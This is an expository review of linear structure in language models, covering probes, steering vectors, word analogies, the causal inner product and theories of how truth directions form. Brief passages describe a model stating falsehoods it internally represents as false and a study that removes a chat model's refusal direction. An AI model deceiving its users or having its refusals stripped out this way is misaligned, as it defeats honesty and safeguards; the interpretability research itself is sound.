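# Linear Structure and Latent Knowledge Inside Large Language Models

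## Activations, directions and two meanings of "unsupervised"

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next piece of text. Its basic training has it predict the next piece over and over, with a small correction to its weights after each round. The training text has no labels showing which sentences are true or which reviews are favorable. Yet researchers can often recover such properties from a trained model with just a weighted sum of the numbers it computes between input and output.

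Researchers use the term linear structure when a property of the text corresponds to a direction in the space of a model's internal numbers. Latent knowledge is information that a model represents internally, whether or not that information appears in its output. A model may output a false statement while representing it internally as false, and a method that reads the representation could in principle reveal the mismatch.

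### From text to a prediction

Nearly all current large language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are whole words, pieces of rarer words or punctuation marks. The model then looks up a vector, or list of numbers, for each token in a learned table. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes every layer as reading from and adding to the residual stream, the running vector for each token.

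Each layer has two parts. Attention copies information from the vectors of other tokens into the vector of the current one, and in these models it can look only backward. A small network known as an MLP (multilayer perceptron) then works on each token's vector separately. Both parts add their output to what is already there. Leaving out some technical details, *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) gives the whole update for one token at layer l as

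h(l) = h(l − 1) + a(l) + f(l),

where h is the token's vector, a is the output of attention and f is the output of the MLP. The value of h at one layer for one token is an activation in the sense that matters here.

*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines a model with 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions. In such a model, a 100-token prompt produces 3,200 activations, or about 13 million numbers.

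To predict the next token, the model uses only the vector at the last position, which is the only position that can attend to the entire text. A table called the unembedding matrix holds one column of numbers for every token in the vocabulary. The model multiplies the last vector by a token's column to get that token's score, or logit, as *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) describes. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising the constant e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total, so that the probabilities sum to 1.

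The model's last step is a linear readout. It gives "Paris" a high score when the final vector points far enough along the column for "Paris". This alone makes it reasonable to look for other information that can be read out the same way.

The way layers communicate is another reason to look for directions. Elhage and colleagues point out that the stream has no preferred axes, since rotating it, and rotating every matrix that touches it to match, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. There is therefore no more reason to expect meaning in coordinate number 1,507 than in a direction that combines all 4,096 coordinates. Information that one layer adds also stays in the stream until a later layer removes it, so distant layers can exchange information through a small part of the space. *Talking Heads* analyzed trained language models, including GPT-2, and found a case in which early layers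 write features into small subspaces that later layers read.

### Reading and moving an activation

A direction is a vector, usually scaled to length 1. The dot product of an activation and a direction, found by multiplying their matching numbers and adding the results, measures how far the activation lies along the direction. This is called the activation's projection onto the direction.

Suppose activations had three numbers instead of 4,096, and the direction d = (0.6, 0.8, 0) tracked how favorable a review is. A favorable review gives the activation (2, 1, −3), whose projection onto d is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 + (−3) × 0 = 2.0. An unfavorable review gives (−3, 1, −3), whose projection is −1.8 + 0.8 + 0 = −1.0. The third number doesn't affect either projection, however large it is, because the third entry of d is 0. The model could therefore use that number to store something unrelated, such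 as the language of the review.

A linear probe is the same calculation with weights that a researcher has fitted to examples without changing the model. It adds a constant to the weighted sum and classifies the review as favorable if the result is above zero.

Finding a principal component requires no examples with known answers. The first principal component of a set of activations is the direction along which they vary the most. The calculation does not identify what that variation represents, which might be how favorable the reviews are or how long they are. Even if the direction does track favorability, the calculation does not determine which end is favorable.

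Steering changes the activation instead of reading it. Adding 3 × d to the unfavorable review's activation gives (−1.2, 3.4, −3), whose projection onto d is 2.0, the same as the favorable one's. The researcher then continues the model's computation from the altered activation and checks whether the output becomes more favorable. This tests whether moving the activation along d affects the model's behavior, whereas a successful probe shows only that the information is present.

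Many experiments score a detector by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that it gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose a truth detector assigns 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 to three true statements, and 0.5 and 0.1 to two false ones. It ranks five of the six true-false pairs correctly, missing only 0.4 against 0.5, so its AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a detector with a high AUROC can still make many errors if its user sets the threshold between "true" and "false" badly.

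### Learned without labels, or found without labels

Papers in this area use "unsupervised" in two different senses, and a reader who confuses them can think a result is more impressive than it is.

"Unsupervised" can describe how the model learned. A model trained only to predict text never receives labels for sentiment, so any representation of sentiment inside it is unsupervised in this sense. The claim is less safe for chat models, which are trained further on answers that people write or rate, because those ratings may act as rough labels for properties such as harmfulness.

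"Unsupervised" can also describe how the researcher searched. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) use it this way in *Representation Engineering*, where by default they extract directions for concepts without using labels. The method still involves human judgment, because they name the concept in their standard prompt and ask the model how much of it a text contains. They see avoiding annotators' bias as one advantage, and consider it important for extracting "superhuman representations". If models ever represent facts that no person can check, people won't be able to label them, and a search without labels may be the only kind available.

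A probe trained on labels can reveal structure that the model learned without them. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known example, Othello-GPT, a small model trained only on sequences of moves from the board game Othello. A linear probe, trained with the positions of the pieces as labels, could recover the state of the board from the model's residual stream. Fitting a probe doesn't change the model's weights, so the labels helped the researchers find the board representation but could not have created it. Labels can still mislead researchers about *which* property the probe has found, so probes need checks of their own.

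The same survey discusses this work alongside sparse autoencoders, networks that learn a large dictionary of directions from a model's activations. Neither the model's training nor the researchers' search for directions uses labels, but someone still has to examine each direction afterward and decide what it represents.

### Word-vector analogies

Evidence that directions can have meanings is older than the transformer. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) presented the models that became known as word2vec, which assign each word a single vector, whatever sentence it appears in. One version, skip-gram, learns its vectors by using each word to predict the words around it.

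In the best-known example, from slightly earlier work that Mikolov and colleagues cite, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a point whose closest word is "queen". The step from "man" to "woman" is roughly the same as the step from "king" to "queen", which would make gender a direction. Mikolov and colleagues built a test of 19,544 such questions, covering relations like capital and country or singular and plural. An answer counted only if the nearest word was exactly the right one. The best model scored 65.6%, whereas random guessing would score close to zero with a vocabulary of this size. Averaging the step over ten example pairs instead of using one raised accuracy by about ten percentage points, an early sign that a direction taken from many pairs is more reliable than one taken from a single pair.

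The score is weaker evidence for directions than it seems, because the procedure excludes the question's three words before it looks for the nearest word. When Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, left them in, the nearest word was one of those three in 98% of cases. He also tried a baseline that ignores the step and returns the nearest neighbor of the third word, so that "banana" gives "bananas" because the two lie close together. This baseline answered 70% of the plural questions correctly.

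There is still evidence for the directions, though. In one of the three sets of vectors that Linzen tested, the full method got 60% over all categories, while the nearest-neighbor baseline got only about 24%. The step adds a good deal, but less than the full method's score alone suggests, and the amount varies greatly by relation.

A broader test showed this variation clearly. *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings* (Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka, 2016) introduced the Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS), which has 99,200 questions spread evenly over 40 relations. The paper's word vectors, trained with another method called GloVe, scored 80.4% on the older test but averaged 28.5% on BATS, even though BATS accepts several correct answers for some questions.

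Part of the gap comes from what the older test contains. Gladkova and colleagues note that questions about capitals and their countries make up more than half of its semantic portion, and capitals happen to be one of the relations that work. A second type of word vector in their study, built directly from counts of which words occur together, shows the range:

| Relation | Example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
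| Capital and country | Athens : Greece | 77% |
| Regular plural | student : students | 71% |
| Opposites of the either-or kind | up : down | 33% |
| Male and female | actor : actress | 25% |
| Part and whole | car : engine | 3% |
| Animal and shelter | fox : den | 0% |

Even for the male-female relation, as in "king" and "queen", adding and subtracting these vectors gave the right answer only a quarter of the time. Gladkova and colleagues leave open whether low accuracy means that the vectors capture the relation poorly or that they capture it in a form that adding and subtracting cannot retrieve. Lee and colleagues take the drop from one test to the other as a sign that a finding of linear structure holds for a particular model, dataset and feature, which seems right.

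### The sentiment neuron

Word vectors represent individual words. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) found something similar for whole passages. They trained a recurrent network, which reads text in order and keeps updating a single internal state, on 82 million Amazon product reviews. The network's only task was to predict the next byte, which is roughly the next character in English text. Its state consisted of 4,096 numbers, called units.

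The researchers then fitted a linear classifier to the state, using reviews labeled positive or negative and a penalty that pushes unneeded weights to zero. OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), a plain-language account of the work, reports that the classifier relied on surprisingly few units, and that one unit carried nearly all the signal. With a single threshold on that unit, the researchers classified movie reviews from the IMDB website with 92.30% accuracy, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096 units.

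Radford and colleagues also fixed the unit's value while the network generated text. At the positive value, the network wrote reviews such as "Best hammock ever!", and at the negative value it wrote complaints. The control was imperfect, since some of the negative samples still contained a cheerful sentence, but the intervention showed that the unit affected what the network wrote.

Only the network's learning was unsupervised, despite the title of OpenAI's account. The researchers used labels to find the unit, and they looked for sentiment in a network trained only on product reviews, where sentiment is about the most useful thing to track. The advantage shrank on other material. On a large set of Yelp reviews of businesses, the full set of units reached 95.22% accuracy, slightly below the 95.64% of a simple classifier based on short word sequences. Radford and colleagues suggest that the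 network had never learned about things like hospitality and atmosphere, which do not come up in product reviews.

A single unit is a direction that lies along a coordinate axis. The recurrent network applied some operations to each unit separately, which made those axes special. A transformer's residual stream has no such special axes, so a search that inspects one coordinate at a time could miss a concept that is easy to find along a direction that combines several coordinates.

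## What it means to represent a concept linearly

Researchers cite word analogies, the Othello-GPT probe and the sentiment neuron as evidence for the linear representation hypothesis, but the three findings support different claims. The analogies concern a difference between word vectors that many pairs share, the probe concerns reading the board state from a weighted sum of activations, and the sentiment neuron both tracked sentiment and affected the network's output.

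Lee and colleagues trace the current use of the term to *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), which describes neural networks as representing features of their input as directions in activation space. Using Google Scholar, Lee and colleagues counted five papers that had used the term by the end of 2022 and 612 by the end of 2025.

That wording leaves open which features it covers. In a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Smith (2024) distinguished a strong form, in which models represent all their features as directions, from a weak form, in which they represent some of them that way. One counterexample refutes the strong form, and researchers have found several, such as models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak form is much harder to test, partly because "represent as a direction" can mean several things.

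### Subspace, measurement and intervention

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) distinguishes three meanings of linear representation. In the subspace sense, the step from "king" to "queen" points in the same direction as the step from "man" to "woman" and every other such pair. In the measurement sense, a linear probe can predict the concept from the activation. In the intervention sense, adding a vector to the activation changes the concept in the output without changing other concepts.

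To connect them, Park and colleagues look only at the model's last step, where it scores each token by the dot product of the final activation, λ, and γ, the token's column of the unembedding matrix. They treat a concept as something that can vary on its own, and specify it by pairs of words that differ only in that concept. Two concepts are causally separable if they can vary independently. Language and gender are causally separable because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" fill all four combinations. English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not, because changing a word into one language rules out changing it into the other.

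The link between the subspace and measurement notions takes one line. The softmax divides every token's value by the same total, which cancels when one probability is divided by another, so

log [P(queen) / P(king)] = λ · (γ(queen) − γ(king)).

If the differences for all male-female word pairs are positive multiples of one vector, then the dot product of λ with that vector increases with the odds for every pair. The vector can therefore be used as a probe.

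Intervention uses a different vector, v. Adding v to the activation changes the log odds of any pair by the dot product of v and the difference between the pair's columns. To change gender alone, v must have a positive dot product with the gender step and a dot product of zero with the step for every separable concept. These conditions don't require v to equal the gender step.

### Reading a concept and changing it

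A small example shows how far apart the two vectors can be. Suppose activations had two numbers,

h = c(1, 0) + s(1, 1) = (c + s, s),

where c tracks whether the next word should be female and s tracks whether it should start with a capital letter. The first number alone mixes the two. The readout that isolates c is (1, −1), because (c + s) − s = c.

The vector that changes only c is (1, 0). If a researcher adds the readout (1, −1) instead, the activation becomes (c + s + 1, s − 1). This lowers s by 1 and raises c by 2, since the readout now gives (c + s + 1) − (s − 1) = c + 2. The model becomes more likely to produce female words and less likely to produce capital letters.

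The readout must not depend on s, so its vector has to be perpendicular to (1, 1), the direction in which s moves the activation. Steering must not change the readout of s, so the steering vector has to be perpendicular to that readout's vector, (0, 1). The same vector could be used for both reading and steering only if the two concepts moved the activation in perpendicular directions.

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) takes the terms "filter" and "pattern" from Haufe and colleagues' 2014 work on brain imaging. A filter is the direction from which a concept is easiest to read, and a pattern is the direction in which the activations move when the concept changes. A linear probe is a filter, and a difference of means is a pattern. On Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures in which the type of bird is correlated with the background, results improved steadily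 as the paper's method moved from the filter toward the pattern.

The difference of means can also include other differences between the two sets of texts. In the example, it equals (1, 0) if the female and male texts have the same average s. If the female texts average 0.5 higher in s, it becomes (1, 0) + 0.5(1, 1) = (1.5, 0.5), and adding it changes the capital letters too. Researchers therefore try to match their contrast pairs closely. A probe can also pick up a correlation. Park and colleagues point out that if French text is disproportionately about men, a probe for language could partly measure gender.

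*Beyond Decodability* (2026) proposes using an encoding probe, which reverses the usual direction and predicts the activation from the properties of the text. In the example, this probe would recover (1, 0) and (1, 1) even if c and s were correlated, provided that the researcher had measured both. Properties the researcher didn't measure could still distort the result.

In real models too, the direction for reading a concept can differ from the direction for changing it. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) finds the two directions more clearly separated for truthfulness and sentiment than for "unknown", the concept of whether the model knows an answer. Probes kept most of their performance when transferred between models from three families, but in most pairs of models the difference of means kept less of its steering effect.

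### The causal inner product

Both conditions in the example use the word "perpendicular", and training does not determine which output vectors are perpendicular. Multiplying every γ by an invertible matrix A and every λ by the inverse of A's transpose preserves all the dot products between activations and output vectors, and therefore all the model's probabilities. But it can change the angles among the output vectors. Park and colleagues conclude there is no obvious reason to expect ordinary angles between concept directions to be meaningful.

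Park and colleagues solve this by choosing a suitable inner product. An inner product is a rule that turns two vectors into a number, as the dot product does, and two vectors are perpendicular under it when that number is zero. A causal inner product makes the directions of causally separable concepts perpendicular. Park and colleagues prove that, given enough separable concepts, such an inner product also converts each concept's reading direction into its changing direction.

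To estimate it, they assume that if a researcher draws a word at random from the vocabulary, learning that it is French gives almost no information about its gender. This leads to

⟨γ, γ′⟩ = γᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ γ′,

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the output vectors, which records how their coordinates vary together. The changing direction is then Cov(γ)⁻¹ times the reading direction. As *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) explains, the result is the same as whitening the output vectors (rescaling them so that they vary equally in every direction, with no correlations) and then taking the ordinary dot product.

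The two-number example can show the formula at work. Give it a vocabulary of four words:

| Word | Output vector |
|---|---|
| king | (−1, 0) |
| queen | (1, −2) |
| King | (−1, 2) |
| Queen | (1, 0) |

Both steps from a male to a female word are (2, −2), twice the readout (1, −1). The covariance matrix has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2), and its inverse has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1). Multiplying the inverse by the readout (1, −1) gives (2 − 1, 1 − 1) = (1, 0), the vector that changes only gender.

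Park and colleagues tested the idea on LLaMA-2 7B, a 2023 model, with 27 concepts, most of them from BATS, an analogy set by Gladkova and colleagues. For each concept, they averaged the steps from one word to the other over all word pairs but one, then checked whether the remaining pair's step pointed the same way. For 26 concepts, the pairs aligned with the average far better than random pairs of words did. The exception was the step from a thing to its part, a relation that older word vectors also failed to capture.

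They then used the formula to build steering vectors. After "Long live the", the model's top choice was "king". As they added more of the male-to-female vector, "queen" rose to first place and "king" fell out of the top five. The vector separated gender from other concepts only approximately, since "queen" also overtook "Queen". The theory predicts that the vector would not affect capitalization, so the order of those two words should not have changed.

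### Do random vectors pass the same test?

Park and colleagues also found that most pairs of their 27 concepts were nearly perpendicular under the causal inner product, and took this as a sign that the inner product reflects how concepts are related in meaning. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) extended the theory to concepts with no natural opposite, such as whether the output is about an animal, and reported similar perpendicular relations between categories and their subcategories.

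In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) reran the later paper's code on cases where its result should not have held. Words for joy came out nearly perpendicular to words for sadness, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions. Categories of unrelated objects also came out nearly perpendicular, and so did categories represented with a random, untrained unembedding matrix.

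They attribute this to the whitening, which could make every token's vector exactly perpendicular to every other if a model had at least as many dimensions as tokens. Suppose six tokens, a to f, are arbitrarily divided into "bleggs" (a, b and c) and "rubes" (d, e and f). The blegg-rube direction is a + b + c − d − e − f, and the direction between two kinds of blegg is a − b. Their dot product is 1 − 1 = 0, so the directions are perpendicular even though the categories are made up.

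Real models have more tokens than dimensions, so the result holds only approximately. But random directions in n dimensions are already nearly perpendicular, with cosines that typically differ from zero by about 1/√n. For Gemma-2B, one of the models in question, which has 2,048 dimensions, that is about 0.02. We would therefore expect a near-zero cosine even from a model that had learned nothing.

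This seems right, within limits. One could reply that joy and sadness may count as separable rather than as opposite ends of one scale, since some contexts make both words more likely, but that doesn't address the nonsense categories or the untrained matrix. Even the exceptions in the original data, where related concepts were not perpendicular, need careful interpretation. The French-to-German and French-to-Spanish directions both subtract French words, and two differences that share a term would overlap even if every word's vector were perpendicular to every other.

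The objection doesn't undermine two of the earlier results, however. If the output vectors were random, we wouldn't expect a held-out pair like "king" and "queen" to align with the average of the other pairs, or a steering vector to raise "queen" and "woman" together. The evidence for shared directions in the last layer is therefore stronger than the evidence that the causal inner product reveals how concepts relate.

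*The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026), which includes all three authors from the 2023 work, drops the assumption that one inner product fits the whole space. The paper describes adding a probe to an activation as a "type mismatch", because a probe is a rule for measuring activations rather than a displacement of one. Its alternative, dual steering, first converts the activation into an average of the output vectors, weighted by the probability the model currently assigns to each token. It then adds the probe to that average and finds the activation that corresponds to the result.

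For a small step, dual steering multiplies the probe by an inverse covariance matrix, as in 2023, but each token is now weighted by its current probability, so the right vector for changing a concept depends on the context. Park, Nief and colleagues prove that, under an idealized assumption about how the concept enters the output, dual steering reaches a chosen probe score with the least disturbance to everything else. In one test on Gemma-3-4B, they steered a sentence toward third-person verbs such as "maintains". Simply adding the probe gave a good deal of probability to the unrelated word "to", which dual steering avoided.

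All of this mathematics concerns the final activation, just before the unembedding. Lee and colleagues point out that experiments usually find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers, where the theorems do not apply. The mathematics is also limited for research on lying because, as Nguyen and Leng (2025) note in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, truthfulness does not correspond to particular pairs of tokens in the way gender does.

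### Which changes of coordinates leave a claim intact

Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that the hypothesis is a family of claims, each of which should specify when two sets of activations count as the same representation. In mathematics, a group is a collection of transformations that can be combined and undone, and its action is what those transformations do to objects. Here the transformations are changes of coordinates.

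Suppose we double the first number of every activation in the example, which gives (2c + 2s, s). The vector that changes only c becomes (2, 0), and the readout becomes (0.5, −1), because 0.5(2c + 2s) − s = c. The cosine between the two vectors drops from 0.71 to 0.45, although the activations contain the same information and c can be recovered just as well.

A claim that *some* readout recovers c survives this change, whereas a claim about the angle between the readout and the steering vector does not. Yao and colleagues sort common measurements in this way:

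| Allowed change of coordinates | What stays the same |
|---|---|
| Any invertible linear map, plus a shift | Whether a linear readout exists; how many dimensions a set of activations spans |
| Rotation or reflection, uniform rescaling, plus a shift | Also angles, cosines and the first principal component |
| Rotation or reflection, plus a shift | Also lengths, distances and the size of a steering vector |

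Attention compares a query vector from one token with key vectors from others. In the standard design, one can transform the queries and apply a compensating transformation to the keys without changing anything the model outputs. The angle between two keys therefore depends on which of many equivalent sets of weights the model uses. The transformation does not change the residual stream, so it gives no reason to doubt angles measured there.

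The distinction also helps identify shifts within a single study. Arditi and colleagues, who looked for a direction behind chat models' refusals, added a difference-of-means vector to the activations at full length. Separately, they scaled the vector to length 1 and removed the activations' component along it. Yao and colleagues accept both operations but note that the vector's length matters only for the addition, and that the success of each operation supports a different claim about "the" refusal direction.

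One objection is that a trained model has one particular set of weights, so its angles are facts about that model even if other weights would have worked equally well. Yao and colleagues agree, but they argue that anyone who draws a more general conclusion has to show that the angles are stable across training runs, which researchers rarely do. Their argument limits what a cosine between a probe and a steering vector can establish, though it doesn't overturn any experimental results.

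### Can the weak form be false?

The weak form is the claim that models represent some features as directions. Finding a feature that no direction captures doesn't contradict this claim, because it doesn't cover every feature. Lee and colleagues conclude that counterexamples cannot directly refute the weak form, although most papers rely on it.

Under the measurement notion, the weak form is true by construction. In any model with a softmax output, even an untrained one, the log odds of "Paris" against "London" as the next token are a weighted sum of the numbers in the final activation, so some feature always has a linear readout. This gives no reason to expect a direction for sentiment or truthfulness.

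Lee and colleagues define linear representation for one feature at a time. A researcher first specifies the model, the location in the model, the definition of the feature, the dataset and the tolerated error. The feature is linearly represented if some set of weights predicts it within that error. The definition of the feature can change the result. In Othello-GPT, linear probes reached only 62–75% accuracy when predicting whether a piece was black or white, but 99% when predicting whether it belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent.

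A claim in this form is falsifiable. Fitting a linear probe with a standard loss function has no poor local solutions, so if the probe does badly despite plenty of data, there is probably no good linear readout. The researcher has to set the tolerance for error in advance. Otherwise, someone could see the Othello results, decide to accept 40% error, and declare that the model represents black and white linearly.

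Lee and colleagues also distinguish the formation of a representation from its use. A model has formed a representation if a linear readout exists, and it uses the representation if changing it in a specified way produces the matching change in the output. A model might compute the language of a text and carry that information through every layer without ever using it. A probe would then succeed, but an intervention would not change the output.

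Claims about use are harder to refute. An intervention may fail because the model doesn't use the representation or because the researcher added the wrong vector, as with (1, −1) in the two-number example. Lee and colleagues' definition makes the intervention part of the claim, so a failure counts only against the claim about that intervention, model and dataset, and a different vector might still have worked.

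## Why linear structure forms and how many features fit

The training objective of a language model rewards it only for giving high probability to the tokens that come next, and contains no term for linear structure. If models still form directions for gender or truth, the cause must be how they compute those probabilities, how training adjusts their weights, or what the training text is like.

### Constant odds and constant offsets

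The simplest explanation relies on the fact that a model's scores are dot products. Suppose that adding "a mother of two" to a prompt about a monarch multiplies the odds of "she" against "he" by 20. The log odds then rise by log 20, or about 3.0. Log odds equal the dot product of the final activation and the difference between the two tokens' output vectors, so the change in the activation, Δ, must satisfy

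Δ · (γ(she) − γ(he)) = 3.0.

Suppose the phrase has the same effect on the odds of "her" against "his" and "queen" against "king", but no effect on the odds of "table" against "chair". Each pair adds an equation for Δ, with 3.0 on the right if the phrase affects the pair and 0 if it doesn't. If the differences between output vectors span the whole space, only one Δ satisfies all the equations. If the phrase affects the odds in the same way in another prompt, the equations are the same, so Δ is the same. A concept that shifts the log odds by the same amounts in every prompt therefore adds the same vector to the activation each time.

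A similar argument applies to the output vectors. If the log odds of "queen" against "king" equal those of "woman" against "man" in every context, then the step from the "king" vector to the "queen" vector has the same dot product with each activation as the step from "man" to "woman". The two steps can therefore differ only in directions perpendicular to every activation.

Real odds are less regular than this. A text about chess changes the odds of "queen" versus "king" differently from the odds of "woman" versus "man", so the argument can explain approximate parallels at best.

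### What gradient descent contributes

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) studies a simplified model of text in which a list of hidden yes-or-no concepts determines the next token, and each combination of concept values has its own token. A context fixes some concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty but leaves gender open, so the next token could be "king" or "queen". The language model learns a vector for each context and each token, and applies a softmax to their dot products to compute the probability of each next token.

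They first prove a version of the constant-odds argument. If a concept's log odds are the same in every context that leaves it open, then its steps between tokens are parallel, apart from any components that have no effect on the odds in those contexts. Independent concepts meet this condition, but concepts in real text often depend on each other.

Their second argument concerns contexts that do fix the concept. If the context makes clear that the ruler is female, "king" has probability zero in this simplified world. A softmax probability can approach zero but never reach it, so training keeps pushing the scores of "king" and "queen" apart.

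A small example shows why this would make different steps parallel. Let the vector for a female context be (1, 1) and the vector for a male context be (−1, 1), and let the step from "king" to "queen" be (a, b). The simplified loss for this pair is

exp(−(a + b)) + exp(−(a − b)).

Many steps make the loss small. The step (10, 5) gives a loss of about 0.0067, but the shorter step (10, 0) gives about 0.00009. Gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the numbers in whatever direction reduces the loss fastest, makes a grow without limit and shrinks b toward zero, so the step's direction approaches that of (1, 0) wherever it starts. The step from "man" to "woman" has the same loss and turns the same way, so the two steps become parallel even though nothing in the loss compares them.

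Researchers call such a tendency an implicit bias. It comes from the training objective and algorithm rather than from an added penalty, as *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-Token Prediction in Linear Models* (2024) explains.

Jiang and colleagues prove that the token steps align in the limit if the context vectors stay fixed. If the context vectors are also trained, and start out perpendicular and equal in length, the step between the contexts aligns with the token steps. The same vector could then be used both to read the concept and to change it. This would help explain why ordinary angles in a trained model can carry meaning, even though the model's probabilities don't determine them.

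The proof covers one concept, two contexts and a simplified loss, which is a small part of next-token prediction. The evidence for broader cases is experimental. In simulations with three to seven concepts and randomly generated dependencies, steps for the same concept had average cosine similarities of at least 0.97. In LLaMA-2 7B, a 2023 model, the step between French and Spanish versions of a sentence aligned better with related word-level steps than with unrelated ones, but the cosine similarities were much lower than in the simulations.

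The simulations also produced nearly perpendicular directions for concepts that did depend on each other. This is another reason not to treat a near-zero cosine as proof that two concepts are unrelated.

### Alignment over the course of training

Results about the limit of endless training do not describe a model at the point when training stops. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned*, solve the whole course of training for a smaller problem. They use a two-layer linear network whose inputs are red or blue squares and circles. They track α, the cosine between the circle-to-square step for red inputs and the same step for blue inputs.

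This cosine affects whether a probe works on new material. Under the paper's approximations, a shape probe fitted to red inputs misclassifies blue inputs at a rate of Φ(−rα). Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and r is half the distance between the blue squares and blue circles divided by their spread along the probe. If r is 2, the probe misclassifies about 2% of blue inputs when α is 1 and 16% when α is 0.5.

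An interaction between the two concepts is what lowers α. It is a component that is positive for red squares and blue circles and negative for the other two classes. Let ν be the strength of this interaction relative to that of shape, measured separately for the inputs (νx) and for the targets the network has to predict (νy). The final alignment is

α = (1 − √(νx νy)) / (1 + √(νx νy)).

With νx = 0.5 and νy = 0.02, the square root is 0.1 and α is 0.9/1.1, or about 0.82. If the targets contain no interaction, α is 1 for any inputs. Yang and colleagues note that next-token prediction may not have such clean targets, since each token in the training text is only one sample from many possible continuations.

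The starting weights matter too. If shape dominates the interaction and the weights start out very small, α can rise close to 1 and stay there for a long time before falling to its final value. Nearly perfect alignment in a partly trained model could therefore be temporary.

Yang and colleagues also prove that, in very wide two-layer networks, two common types of nonlinearity never increase a positive α and generally reduce it. They tested this idea in Gemma 4 E2B, a small open model, by removing the nonlinearity from the MLP just before the final activation. Alignment rose for all 18 translation concepts they tried, such as English to Spanish, though probes improved by only about one percentage point on average. The test supports the predicted effect of nonlinearities but doesn't show that the equations describe how a language model trains.

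### How often the related terms appear together

In these theories, the statistics of the data determine how linear a representation becomes. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) looks for such an effect in GPT-J (2021) and two OLMo models (2024), which are real models with public training data. It examines 24 factual relations, such as the one between a country and its capital.

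Their form of linear structure is a map rather than a single direction. Let s be the activation for the subject at a middle layer and o the final activation from which the model predicts the object. A relation is linear to the extent that one matrix W and one vector b give

o ≈ Ws + b

for all its subjects. In "Miles Davis plays the", for example, the map should take the activation for "Miles Davis" to one that produces "trumpet", and it should work for other musicians too. The researchers estimated W by measuring how small changes in s affect o, averaged over eight examples. They then used the map to edit the subject's activation so that the model would name a different object, such as "guitar". The share of successful edits is the relation's causality score.

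For the OLMo models, a relation's causality score correlated at 0.82 with how often, on average, its subjects and objects appeared together in a training sequence. The counts covered the training data up to each of eight points in training. Correlations with the frequency of the subjects or objects alone were weaker, at 0.66 and 0.59.

Scores were consistently above 0.9 once the pairs in a relation had appeared together often enough:

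| Model | Average co-occurrences needed |
|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | About 1,000 |
| GPT-J (6B) | About 2,000 |
| OLMo-1B | About 4,000 |

It made little difference when the pairs appeared in training. Relations that passed the threshold early usually had good linear maps early, including at the first checkpoint the researchers tested, after 41 billion tokens.

A model can know a fact without having a good linear map for it. With five examples in the prompt, OLMo-7B named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time, but only 44% of the edits worked. A star and its constellation had appeared together in the training data only about 21 times on average. The model must recall these facts in a way that a single linear map for the whole relation doesn't capture.

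The relationship was strong enough that a regression fitted to OLMo-7B could estimate how often objects appeared in GPT-J's training data without access to it. The estimates were within a factor of ten 65% of the time, compared with 42% for a regression based on output probabilities. The advantage was smaller for a regression fitted to GPT-J and applied to OLMo-7B, at 49% against 41%.

None of this establishes that co-occurrence causes linearity. Frequent relations may differ from rare ones in other ways, such as regularity, and the study did not train models on altered frequencies to test for causation. Lee and colleagues list both the causal question and the possibility of other factors as open problems.

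### How a truth direction could form

Truth is harder to explain with word statistics, because it has no word pairs like "king" and "queen". Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) suggest an explanation in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*. If true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones, a model can predict text better by tracking whether the text so far has been true.

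To check the premise, they used 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labeled about 2% of event mentions as certainly false. Two mentions from the same article were both labeled false about twice as often as expected by chance. This is only indirect evidence, because the labels record whether a text presents an event as having happened, not whether the sentence is true. For example, "The talks did not take place" can be a true sentence even though it contains an event labeled certainly false.

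Their main experiment uses artificial text. Each sequence has two subjects, each followed by an attribute, as in "France, Paris, Churchill, British". With probability ρ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. Knowing which case applies improves the prediction of the second attribute by up to the entropy of ρ, which is 1 bit when ρ is 0.5 and about 0.08 bits when ρ is 0.99.

In a one-layer transformer, the truth signal comes from comparing the input with what the model has memorized. The subject adds its memorized attribute to the running sum and subtracts itself, and the attribute likewise adds its memorized subject and subtracts itself. These four contributions cancel if the pair is correct and all remain if it is wrong.

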